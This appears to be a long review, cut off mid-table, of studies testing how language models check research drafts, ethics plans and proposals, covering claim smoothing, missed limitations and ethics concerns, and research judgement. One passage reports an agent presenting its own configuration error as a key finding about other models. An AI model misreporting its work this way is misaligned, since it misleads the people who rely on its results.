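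The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have a related fault. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined reports that combine many sources. This task most resembles a model check when the model compares a draft with the literature. They call a claim smoothed if it has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents allow. One report stated that a method for training models without sharing data "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data. In the sources, the method reduced the problem, but performance still fell as the data became more uneven.

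On one set of 65 research questions, an AI judge rated 27% to 29% of the conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models as materially smoothed. The share was 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 59% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The judge may be too strict, since a human rater agreed with only 62% of its judgements that a claim was materially smoothed.

This is partly because the models opened few of the documents they cited. One of the GPT-5.6 models opened 19% of them, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results and short extracts. Reading only an abstract carries a similar risk. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. That test used one model and one publisher's journals.

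Models may also overrate how believable sweeping statements are. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions and statements about whole categories more highly than either laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them.

Smooth prose makes these faults harder to notice, and a summary that reads better than the author's own may be less faithful to the paper. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated summaries by other people and by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing who had written them. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence.

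The last fault, leaving out the most serious problem, can happen when the checker mislabels a problem's severity. One paper checked by Bianchi and colleagues wrongly claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. The checker found the mistake but marked it as minor, while the human reviewer considered it substantive. A summary that listed only the mistakes the checker labeled substantive would have omitted it.

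### An invented example

Suppose the psychologist's draft reports that students who read distressing stories later recalled two fewer words out of 20 than students who read neutral ones. The draft adds three caveats:

- All the students came from one university.
- The difference appeared when students had to write the words down from memory, but not when they only had to recognise them in a list.
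- The difference appeared ten minutes after the reading and was gone the next day.

A chatbot summarises the result like this: "Among students at one university, reading distressing news reduced the number of words they could write down from memory by two out of 20." Every part of that summary is true, but it omits the third caveat.

A co-author who has read only the summary plans a larger follow-up and schedules the memory test for a week after the reading, when the students are next in class. The test shows no difference. The co-author decides that the first result was a fluke and drops it from a grant application, although anyone who had read the draft would have expected no difference after a week.

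### Models' lists of limitations

Researchers also ask models to list a paper's limitations, or weaknesses that restrict what its results show. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 test cases by planting limitations in papers on language technology, for example by removing an important comparison or replacing a suitable dataset with an unsuitable one. They told the models which aspect of each paper to examine and let them name three limitations. In a sample that people graded, GPT-4o identified 45.9% of the planted limitations, while human experts identified 82.0%.

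GPT-4o's answers were also less specific than people's. An automated grader gave each answer up to five points for how closely and specifically it described the planted limitation, and zero if the answer missed it. Counting only the limitations each side found, the averages work out to about 2.6 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for people. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) similarly describes how models given a plain request often give stock criticisms, such as possible bias in the dataset, or repeat limitations that the authors have already stated.

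Authors' own lists of limitations are also an imperfect standard. According to *BAGELS* (2025), authors who are required to state limitations sometimes give generic or irrelevant ones. *LimGen* (2024) examined 60 papers and found that in over half of them, a reader could not easily work out the stated limitation from the rest of the text. The authors knew things about their study that they had not written down, and a model that has only the paper can't be expected to know them.

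Comparisons with reviewers' lists also need care, because reviewers differ a great deal from one another. When Xu and colleagues compared the limitations GPT-4o listed with those that reviewers had raised about papers submitted to ICLR 2025, only 15.9% of all the limitations on either list were on both. But in the study by Kim and colleagues, a second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and a single AI reviewer raised 27.1%.

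Newer models write much longer lists of concerns. Fichtl and colleagues counted a median of 36 concerns in GPT-5's reviews and 11 in human ones. GPT-5 covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than another human did, but this advantage almost disappeared once the team adjusted for length. GPT-5 also proposed an action for every concern, often a new experiment or analysis, while human reviewers more often asked for clarification or a change of wording.

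The newest models also draw their criticisms from different parts of a paper than human reviewers do. Ghosh and colleagues found that 62% of the weaknesses listed by four GPT and Claude models from 2026 drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers from before 2025. (The models' papers had appendices of at least 15 pages and the humans' papers at least 10, which may explain a little of the gap.) The models mostly raised fine technical details and almost never questioned the opening pages, where authors explain why the problem matters. An author with long proofs in the appendix will welcome this scrutiny. But readers learn little about the main idea from a list of such limitations, and its length may make a sound paper look weak.

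### What has been measured to help

The best remedy so far for smoothed claims is to give the model both the full sources and explicit instructions. Singha Roy and colleagues had two models write reports again under different conditions. In some, the models received the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of claims that were still materially smoothed.

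| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions helped most when the models had the evidence needed to follow them. The main conclusions often stayed the same, but the models removed overconfident wording and added missing limitations.

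Splitting up the task also helps. Zyskind had models judge whether a question was open and check each cited paper separately, then assembled a fixed answer from the results. The share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that clearly identified an open question as open rose from 8% to 95%. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o extracts from related papers to help it list limitations, its success rate on planted limitations rose from 45.9% to 61.9%.

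Another option is to require every warning to include a quoted passage or another exact location, such as a line of code, as PaperDoctor does. On a separate set of 40 papers, Lin and colleagues found such evidence in 45.2% of the points made by human referees and 2.2% of those made by another AI reviewer. They did not test PaperDoctor without the requirement, so it is unknown whether the requirement reduces false alarms. It does make false alarms easier to reject, because an author can go straight to the passage and check the criticism.

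A quotation is less useful when the warning is about something missing. Claude wrongly criticized the air pollution study for leaving out its calibration procedure and supported the criticism with a real quotation, but the procedure was elsewhere in the paper. To test a warning like that, the author has to search the rest of the paper. Quotations would not have revealed the omission in the chatbot's summary of the memory experiment either, because the draft supports every claim in the summary. The co-author could have caught the omission by listing the draft's three caveats and looking for each one in the summary.

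## Which ethical concerns models flag and which they miss

A list of ethical concerns is harder to check against a draft than a summary is, because the draft may never mention the most important concern. Researchers therefore usually compare the model's list with one drawn up by ethicists. Hey and colleagues did this with reports by GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

### One study plan, two ethicists and ten model reports

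The plan, about 1,700 words long, was to study how the language in beauty videos made by or for young girls had changed since 2020. The researchers would find videos on YouTube and TikTok through hashtags such as #tweenbeauty, get transcripts, and sort these into themes using several programs, including ChatGPT. They would collect no personal identifiers except public usernames.

One ethicist had more than ten years' experience with clinical trials, and the other was a philosophy professor who had served on ethics committees for more than five years. Each wrote an analysis. Hey and colleagues then ran the free chat version of each model five times with nearly the same instructions. Two team members sorted the contents of all twelve reports into 15 issues.

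| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5 runs) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (of 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in data collection | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability of the children | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Justification for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in subject selection | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Openness about methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance with the platforms' policies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
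| Whether the methods suit the question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the study involves human subjects at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan for sharing the findings | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Conflict of interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two figures here differ from published ones. Hey and colleagues write that the two ethicists raised eleven issues in total, but one raised five and the other ten, with three in common, so the total is twelve. The published table also lists the plan to share the findings as an issue raised in five GPT-4o runs and no Claude runs, while the accompanying text gives three and four. The text is probably right, because its counts reproduce the reported average of 7.6 issues per run for each model, whereas the table's counts would give 8.0 for GPT-4o and 6.8 for Claude.

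All ten runs raised the three issues on which the ethicists agreed. The instructions made this easier by listing seven common categories of concern as examples, including privacy, vulnerable populations and informed consent. The ethicists saw the same examples, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show what a model would raise if someone asked only whether a plan was ethical.

The examples included neither of the two issues that every run missed. One ethicist counted the AI tools' energy use as a downside of the study. The other asked whether the study involved human subjects, since the researchers would collect public videos without contacting anyone or gathering private information. The answer affects which rules apply. All ten model reports discussed whether the researchers could justify not seeking consent, but none addressed whether this kind of study requires consent.

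The models' reports also included three issues that neither ethicist mentioned. One was data security, which came up in seven of the ten runs. The plan already provided for secure storage, so the ethicists may have considered the issue and found nothing to add. The counts don't show whether they did, because they record only whether a report mentioned an issue. Hey and colleagues found the models' reports credible and coherent overall, but did not score the advice on each issue.

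### Running the check again

Most researchers will probably run an ethics check only once. In this test, GPT-4o raised an average of 6.2 of the ethicists' 12 issues per run, and Claude raised an average of 6.0. Across all five runs, GPT-4o raised 8 of the issues and Claude raised 9. The two models together raised 10.

Rarely mentioned issues benefit most from repetition. Claude raised possible harm to the research team, who might find the videos upsetting to work with, in one run out of five. If that is how often it raises the issue in general, and the runs are independent:

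- Chance that one run misses the issue = 80%
- Chance that five runs all miss it = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%
- Chance that ten runs all miss it = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If the issue appears in one run in five, it would take 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But that rate is a very rough estimate, because with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends from under 1% to about 72%. Models may also be able to raise an issue that never appeared. If they raised environmental cost in a quarter of their runs, there would still be about a 6% chance of not seeing it in any of ten runs.

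Repetition helps less when a model has a consistent gap. GPT-4o raised bias in subject selection in all five runs and Claude in none. A researcher who kept rerunning Claude would probably have gone on missing it, while one run of GPT-4o would have supplied it. If five of the ten runs had raised the issue at random, all five would have come from the same model less than 1% of the time. (This was the most uneven of the 15 issues, so chance is a slightly better explanation than that figure suggests.)

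Both models are now old, and few tests have run newer models repeatedly on study plans. A Nautilus article about how models treat animals describes a test of GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, that did not use research material. In six of ten runs, the model listed animal welfare among the ten most pressing ethical issues, but never in the top three. At that rate, a single run would miss it 40% of the time, and a set of three runs about 6% of the time. The article also reports that in 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually did not raise animal welfare when judging a story in which a neighbour's farm animals were poisoned.

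### Why the reports had about eight issues

Reports from both models contained six to nine issues, most often eight. Hey and colleagues suspect that the number depends more on the length of answer models are built to give than on the study itself.

Their instructions probably had a similar effect, because they called for 500 to 1,000 words, including an explanation, an evaluation and recommendations on each issue. With eight issues, that leaves roughly 60 to 125 words for each, so a ninth would have made the others very short. Most reports may have left out an issue such as the platforms' policies for lack of room.

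A steady number of issues per report is also a poor measure of how worrying a plan is. Hey and colleagues point out that a good ethics review can raise no issues if there are none worth raising. Researchers could test this suspicion by giving the models a plan with almost no ethical risk, such as a reanalysis of old rainfall records. If the reports still listed eight issues, the number would be meaningless. A researcher who cares more about coverage than explanation could ask for every possible concern in one line each, then ask for details on the plausible ones.

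### Checking a document against rules

Many ethics checks compare a document with a rule, such as whether the consent form explains how to withdraw or whether the paper names the committee that approved the study. These checks have definite answers, but questions about who might be harmed, and whether the knowledge gained would justify it, often don't. Joel Seah, who proposed committee-specific models with Porsdam Mann and colleagues, similarly separates "mundane" uses, such as screening applications before review, from uses that influence a committee's ethical analysis. Zhao (2025) reports in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* that supporters of AI in ethics review hope models will catch errors and omissions and leave people more time for the complex questions.

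*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tests only how well models check compliance with rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot checked the participant information sheets for six clinical trials against the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. Each model answered 32 set questions about each application, and two reviewers judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. Claude was the most accurate, found the most departures from the guidance and made up the least information. The reviewers rated 77.6% of its answers "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot.

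This task was narrow. Some questions were about undefined abbreviations and British spelling. For others, the model had to find the section on the right to withdraw, or underline any departure from the standard wording on data protection. On risk, it only had to confirm that the sheet had a section on possible risks and copy it out, so a sheet that mentioned headaches but left out liver damage would have passed.

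A Japanese test also mainly measured how well models find information, which is only the first step in assessing a protocol's risks. In *Ethical review of clinical research with generative AI* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o correctly identified a study's objectives 80% of the time and its design 100% of the time, and GPT-4 was slightly less accurate. The test used mock documents published by the Japanese health ministry, and complex PDFs caused problems. Versions of the models customised for the task gave more accurate and more repeatable answers than standard prompts did. The published version, *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (2025), describes the work as the first phase of a larger project to support ethical evaluation.

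*More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (Besançon and Isenberg, 2026) is the most recent of these tests and the closest to a check on a finished draft. It used ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking. Besançon and Isenberg examined 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of a data visualisation conference, looking for statements of ethics committee approval, approval numbers, and statements that participants had given informed consent. Of the 189 papers that involved human participants, only 26 reported both approval and consent, and only 6 of those also gave an approval number.

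One of the two researchers read each year's papers, and ChatGPT answered the same questions. For the 131 papers from 2025, the researcher and ChatGPT directly contradicted each other 25 times. The researcher was right 14 times and ChatGPT 11 times. ChatGPT sometimes found statements that the researcher had overlooked, such as in an image or the acknowledgements, but at other times it misinterpreted the wording. An author could therefore catch some oversights by comparing a person's answers with the model's, but this would not reveal statements that both missed.

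Besançon and Isenberg themselves found some of the wording hard to classify. For example, one paper reported that "participants first provided informed consent under our IRB protocol", which might mean that the ethics committee had approved that particular study, or only that the researchers had followed its general guidelines. A model that simply answers yes when asked about approval hides this ambiguity.

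A model can also answer correctly about a paper's text and still mislead readers about the research. Several of Besançon's earlier papers lacked the required statements, but investigations found that the researchers had followed the applicable procedures. Besançon had earlier helped to investigate a French research institute where a single approval number appeared in more than 248 papers on different populations and in different countries. A model that read any one of those papers would have found an approval number, but only someone who compared the papers or asked for the approval document could have seen the problem.

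Models also seem to be worse at noticing that a required statement is missing than at recognising one that is present. *Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment* tested whether models could tell if life science papers reported responsible research practices, such as randomisation and blinding. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the practice, and the models made more errors when a paper did not report the practice. A high accuracy score can hide this tendency to answer "yes". If 95 of 100 papers state that a committee approved the study, a model that always answers "yes" is 95% accurate but misses all five omissions.

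### Analysing a case

Fewer studies test whether a model can reason about a study's ethics. Kannan Sridharan and Gowri Sivaramakrishnan gave four models seven case studies of clinical research. They asked the models whether the eligibility rules were suitable, whether any participants were vulnerable, what the consent form should disclose, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a placebo (an inactive treatment) was acceptable. Giving sick people a placebo is hard to defend if an effective treatment exists.

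The models gave similar answers on most points. With a single prompt, they sometimes did less well at judging the placebo, identifying risks to participants and suggesting ways to reduce them. Further prompts improved the answers in all three areas. In *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan recommend breaking a complex task into smaller steps or combining several very specific prompts.

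This is useful advice, but specific prompts change what the test measures. A researcher who asks whether a placebo is justified has already noticed that it might be a problem, and the model's answer may then help with the analysis. The results therefore measure how well models discuss a known concern more than whether they would raise an unexpected one. The same models also wrote consent forms for the seven cases, and some of the forms failed to state potential risks. A researcher who has a model draft a consent form should not assume that the model will notice what it left out.

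In *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026), the two researchers later tested newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 12 real authorship disputes from 2020. Journal editors had brought these cases to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an international advisory body, whose members had given their own advice. The disputes concern publication ethics, a neighbouring field, so the evidence is indirect, but authors face the same questions when they decide whom to name on a draft. In one case, a co-author wanted to be removed from a published article because of allegations about the lead author's conduct. COPE's members advised against it because the co-author had earned the credit and the allegations were unrelated to the science.

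The two researchers scored the models' advice from 1 to 5 in seven areas. Gemini and DeepSeek both scored 5 for how easy their advice was to act on. For identifying the ethical issues, Gemini scored 3.91, its lowest reported score, and DeepSeek scored 3.82, which tied for its lowest. Gemini's score for identifying issues was 3.55 with a minimal prompt and 4.09 with more detailed prompts. So the models could give clear, practical advice without identifying all the ethical issues.

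Both models missed some points about law and copyright, which Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan call a "legal blind spot". These points can be decisive. In one case, an accepted paper's authors stopped answering emails, and COPE's members warned of legal and copyright problems if they had not signed a publishing agreement. In the study by Hey and colleagues, the question of whether collecting the videos complied with the platforms' policies appeared in only one run of each model. In both studies, the missed concern depended on an agreement that was not in the document given to the model.

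The models also made sensible suggestions that COPE had not, such as a published statement in which an author dissociates themselves from a colleague. But COPE publishes its cases and advice online, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Agreement with COPE is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the same agreement on new cases would be.

Building more concerns into the request can also widen a model's analysis. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype for social scientists, who often find that ethics rules designed for medicine fit their work badly. A researcher enters a study plan, a field and a country. The software sends these to Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to apply six essential principles, such as informed consent and confidentiality, and six more where relevant. The second group includes cultural sensitivity, care for people who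 have experienced trauma, and the choice between recognition and anonymity. The standard advice is to hide participants' names, but someone interviewed about their life's work may want credit for it.

A list like this should make omissions less random because it prompts the model to consider each principle every time. But it covers only the principles someone thought to include, and EthicAlly's twelve include neither environmental impact nor whether a study involves human subjects.

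### Harms to people outside the study

Ethics committees mainly protect a study's participants, but its results can also harm people who never took part. This is a particular concern in AI research, which may produce a model that anyone can download. A check that covers only consent and privacy would miss most of these harms.

AI developers also often fail to describe the risks of their own models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined model cards, the documents in which developers describe the models they share on the website Hugging Face. Of 64,116 cards with a section on risks, about 85% said nothing substantive there, mostly because the developers had left the template unchanged. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract and classify the risks in the remaining cards, then compared them with risks listed in research frameworks and with harmful incidents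 reported in the news.

| Type of harm | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud and disinformation | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic output (44% of their risks) and technical failures (37%). These problems account for about half of the incidents. Developers rarely wrote about people misusing a model that works as intended. One developer warned in a model card that a video model "outputs realistic faces" but didn't mention scams. The share of incidents is an imperfect standard, because news reports cover sudden events more than slow ones such as job losses.

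Models learn from text people wrote, so they might repeat the same emphasis. Rao and colleagues did not test this, and the ten reports on the beauty videos are only weak evidence for it. Eight of them did mention harm to the community, but none mentioned harm to the environment. For now, an author about to release a model or dataset can reduce the risk by asking separately who might misuse it and how.

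Researchers often leave out such harms too. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, collected 1,580 ethics statements from papers on language technology. More than a third of the papers named no ethical concern. The rest most often mentioned bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic output and environmental impact. The team also surveyed 200 people, and those outside the profession raised many concerns missing from the statements, including isolation, over-dependence and the loss of critical thinking.

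Karamolegkou and colleagues then gave the statements to four small models from 2024 and asked them to list the ethical concerns. The models mostly agreed with human readers but tended to list more concerns, partly because they ignored negation. One statement said that the authors foresaw no significant harm and that their work promoted privacy protection, but three of the four models listed privacy as a concern.

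That answer was wrong because the task was to report the concerns named in the statement. If the models had been checking the research for ethical problems, it might have raised a useful question, since authors can be mistaken about their own work. But the models had seen only the statement and apparently reacted to the word "privacy", so they gave no reason to think the authors were mistaken. Direct tests of whether a model can find ethical problems in an AI paper itself are harder to find.

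### Completeness without an answer key

Calculating recall in any of these comparisons requires a complete list of the real problems, but ethicists draw up different lists, and nobody can say which is complete. For the reports on the beauty videos, the table shows how much the share of issues found in an average run changes with whose list is used as the answer key.

| Answer key | Issues | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
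|---|---|---|---|
| Issues that both ethicists raised | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| The clinical trials ethicist's issues | 5 | 60% | 68% |
| The philosophy professor's issues | 10 | 62% | 56% |
| Issues that either ethicist raised | 12 | 52% | 50% |
| Issues that anyone raised, including the models | 15 | 51% | 51% |

The same ten reports can therefore support a claim of perfect recall or of around 50% recall, depending on whose list of issues is used. If a study finds that a model identified "all" the ethical issues in a set of proposals, it means all the issues on the list it used, which is easier when the list is short. People do no better when measured against someone else's list, as the clinical trials ethicist raised only three of the philosophy professor's ten issues.

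Committees' records would make a larger answer key, but they have gaps too. In animal research, applicants should consider replacing the animals with another method. Faunalytics' *How Ethics Committees Review Animal Research*, a summary of published research, suggests that committees often approve studies without thoroughly discussing replacement, likely benefits or scientific validity. If testers used the concerns in a committee's minutes as the answer key, they might count a model's suggestion of a suitable alternative to animals as a false alarm.

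The Animals in Science Committee, which advises the British government on animal research, thinks it very likely that some licence applicants already use language models, with checking applications for ethical risks among the probable uses. In a letter to a minister, *Generative AI in animals in science* (2026), the committee asks for clear guidance and recommends reserving judgement until there has been further investigation. It warns that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and that one invented reference could be disastrous if it helped to justify a licence. Both problems are a particular risk for an applicant who hopes to hear that there is no alternative to using animals.

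The objection is sound, but it hardly applies to rule checks, such as looking for an approval statement. Almost any competent reviewer would also raise certain concerns, such as the vulnerability of children in the beauty videos. A model that missed those would fail a basic test, even if nobody could list every concern.

Two ethicists who list different concerns also don't necessarily disagree. The clinical trials ethicist never rejected the professor's point about harm to the research team, and might have accepted it if shown it. Testers could check by showing ethicists each concern and asking whether it is sound, as Kim and colleagues did with scientific criticisms. This would measure precision, which can be done without a complete list of valid concerns. Some disagreements would remain, particularly about how much a concern matters, but testers could distinguish them from omissions.

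Hey and colleagues answer the objection differently. They accept that no ethics report is exhaustive, whether a person or a model wrote it, and they see the model's list as an aid to the researcher's own thinking. One sound concern the researcher had overlooked is then useful, even if the list omits five others. Their answer is convincing for early planning, the stage they have in mind.

A researcher who takes the absence of a concern as permission is assuming that the model's list of concerns is complete, which no test has shown. Suppose a psychologist asks a model to check the ethics of a planned experiment that gives students stories, and receives eight well-explained concerns about consent, privacy and data storage. None of them mentions that a student who recently lost a relative might be given a story about a fatal accident. The eight concerns would still improve the plan, but they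 wouldn't justify concluding that the stories themselves are acceptable.

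## Whether finding faults amounts to expert judgement

A psychologist with eight sound ethical concerns still has to decide whether any of them is a reason to change the study or abandon it. Technical warnings also require judgement. If a model reports that a test's figures don't fit the number of students, the psychologist can check this within minutes by redoing the calculation. But the psychologist can't calculate whether drawing all the students from one university is a fatal weakness. That depends on how much the paper claims, whether distressing news is likely to affect other people's memory differently, and what a broader sample would cost. Two competent people may agree on all three points and still disagree about whether the weakness is fatal.

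A model that finds many errors could still be poor at judging which ones matter, or whether the project was worth doing. Researchers have begun to test this kind of judgement separately.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

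Most of these judgements were too unreliable to use as an answer key. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher, preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

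Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The lowest score was about 41%, and guessing would average 50%. Several models were newer than Fable 5, including Claude Opus 5, but they all scored within the range that guessing could produce.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Baig and colleagues place Fable 5 narrowly above chance, but if all 19 models had been guessing independently, there would have been nearly a 40% chance that at least one would score above 60%. The pairs also reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times, so the real margin of error is wider. The lowest score, about 41%, is also compatible with guessing, so it doesn't show that the model's judgement is worse than chance.

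The test is better at showing a gap between models and people. The 95% confidence intervals are about 50% to 69% for Fable 5 and 67% to 85% for the experts, so they barely overlap. Models newer than Fable 5 show no sign of closing the gap. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real ability, but this result comes from the same 92 pairs.

A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made much effort. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is fair, and a model given more time and background might give a better answer. But ten minutes was enough for the researchers to reach judgements that other experts often shared.

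The recorded discussions also show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Pointing to a passage or a paper could settle most of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. A model that finds errors well might help with the misreadings, but it would have no obvious advantage on the rest.

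### When a result can settle the question

Models do much better when an experiment can test their answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception. Public benchmarks measured whether the methods worked. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

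*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a larger part of the research process. A model had to design a series of experiments on a set problem, interpret the results and decide what to try next, while another model wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Although the test had only eight tasks, it is strong evidence that models can plan research, not only find faults in it.

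Sherburn's definition of research taste includes choosing interesting problems, but *TasteVal* supplies the problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, also tested the choice of problem. They asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, and compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. Graders saw one of each, without knowing which was which, and judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

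Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost all the models released in 2026. However, they mostly found the models' research questions less valuable than Snyder's. The human graders, who were doctoral candidates in the field, did not consistently agree on the questions' value. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a question partly because a person asked it, but this is hard to reconcile with their study's design, because the graders did not know who had asked which question.

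A current model may well suggest a better control group for a psychologist's experiment on how distressing news affects memory. The psychologist has much less reason to trust its opinion on whether that question deserves two years of work.

### Picking out what matters most

An author also needs to know which items in a report to deal with first. Bianchi and colleagues' checker marked some substantive mistakes as minor, and respondents at AAAI-26 thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem after planting weaknesses in six applications to a British research funder. The models' comments were largely valid, but they concentrated on compliance with requirements rather than on the proposal as a whole.

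Thorne and colleagues found that language models caught more of the planted weaknesses when they reviewed a proposal section by section than when they reviewed it in a single request. A "council" of five simulated reviewers, including a methods sceptic and an ethics assessor, did no better than the single request. The team ran small models on its own machines to keep the proposals confidential, so the best models of 2026 may do better.

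Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested stronger models on tasks from its own work. In a first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those that called for judgement.

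GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Looking at the empty answers would have been enough to find the fault, but there was no reason to look at them without first doubting the result.

The group repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models still struggled to pick out the key findings. They also tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

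Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and Epoch's own staff set the standard. The 82% average is impressive, but the missing 18% could include the main point, and an author can't tell whether a fluent report has left it out.

### What it means when scores agree

Another way to test judgement is to have models and experts evaluate the same papers. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) used evaluations from The Unjournal, which pays experts to assess working papers in economics and social science and publishes the results. The experts rate each paper on seven criteria, give a range to show their uncertainty and explain their views in writing. GPT-5 Pro did the same for 60 papers, using a single prompt that included the experts' guidelines.

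GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with an expert's at least as well as two experts' rankings agreed with each other. Its written evaluations were less consistent, covering the criteria unevenly and raising the experts' main concerns about some papers but not others. Its ratings were also closer together than the experts'.

Bunching matters because a ranking ignores the distances between scores. Suppose an expert and a model rate three papers by percentile, where 90 means better than 90% of comparable papers:

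| Paper | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 66 |
| B | 50 | 69 |
| C | 90 | 72 |

The expert and the model rank the three papers in the same order, but the expert rates A very poor and C excellent, while the model rates all three fairly good. A's author would not learn from the model's rating that the paper has serious problems.

Bunching can also inflate a simple count of matching scores. Suppose an expert gives 90 out of 100 abstracts a 4 and the other ten a 3. A model gives out the same number of 4s and 3s but picks its ten weak abstracts at random. On average, the two will give the same score to 82 abstracts (81 fours and one three), and they will never differ by more than a point, but the model will have identified only one of the expert's ten weak abstracts.

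A better measure is the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between abstracts with the differences between raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when the scores are unrelated, as in this example. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) reports it for 160 abstracts from a research meeting at a children's hospital. Two of 14 senior researchers scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and three models scored every abstract.

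| Criterion | Models with one another | ChatGPT-5 with people | Gemini 3 Pro with people | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
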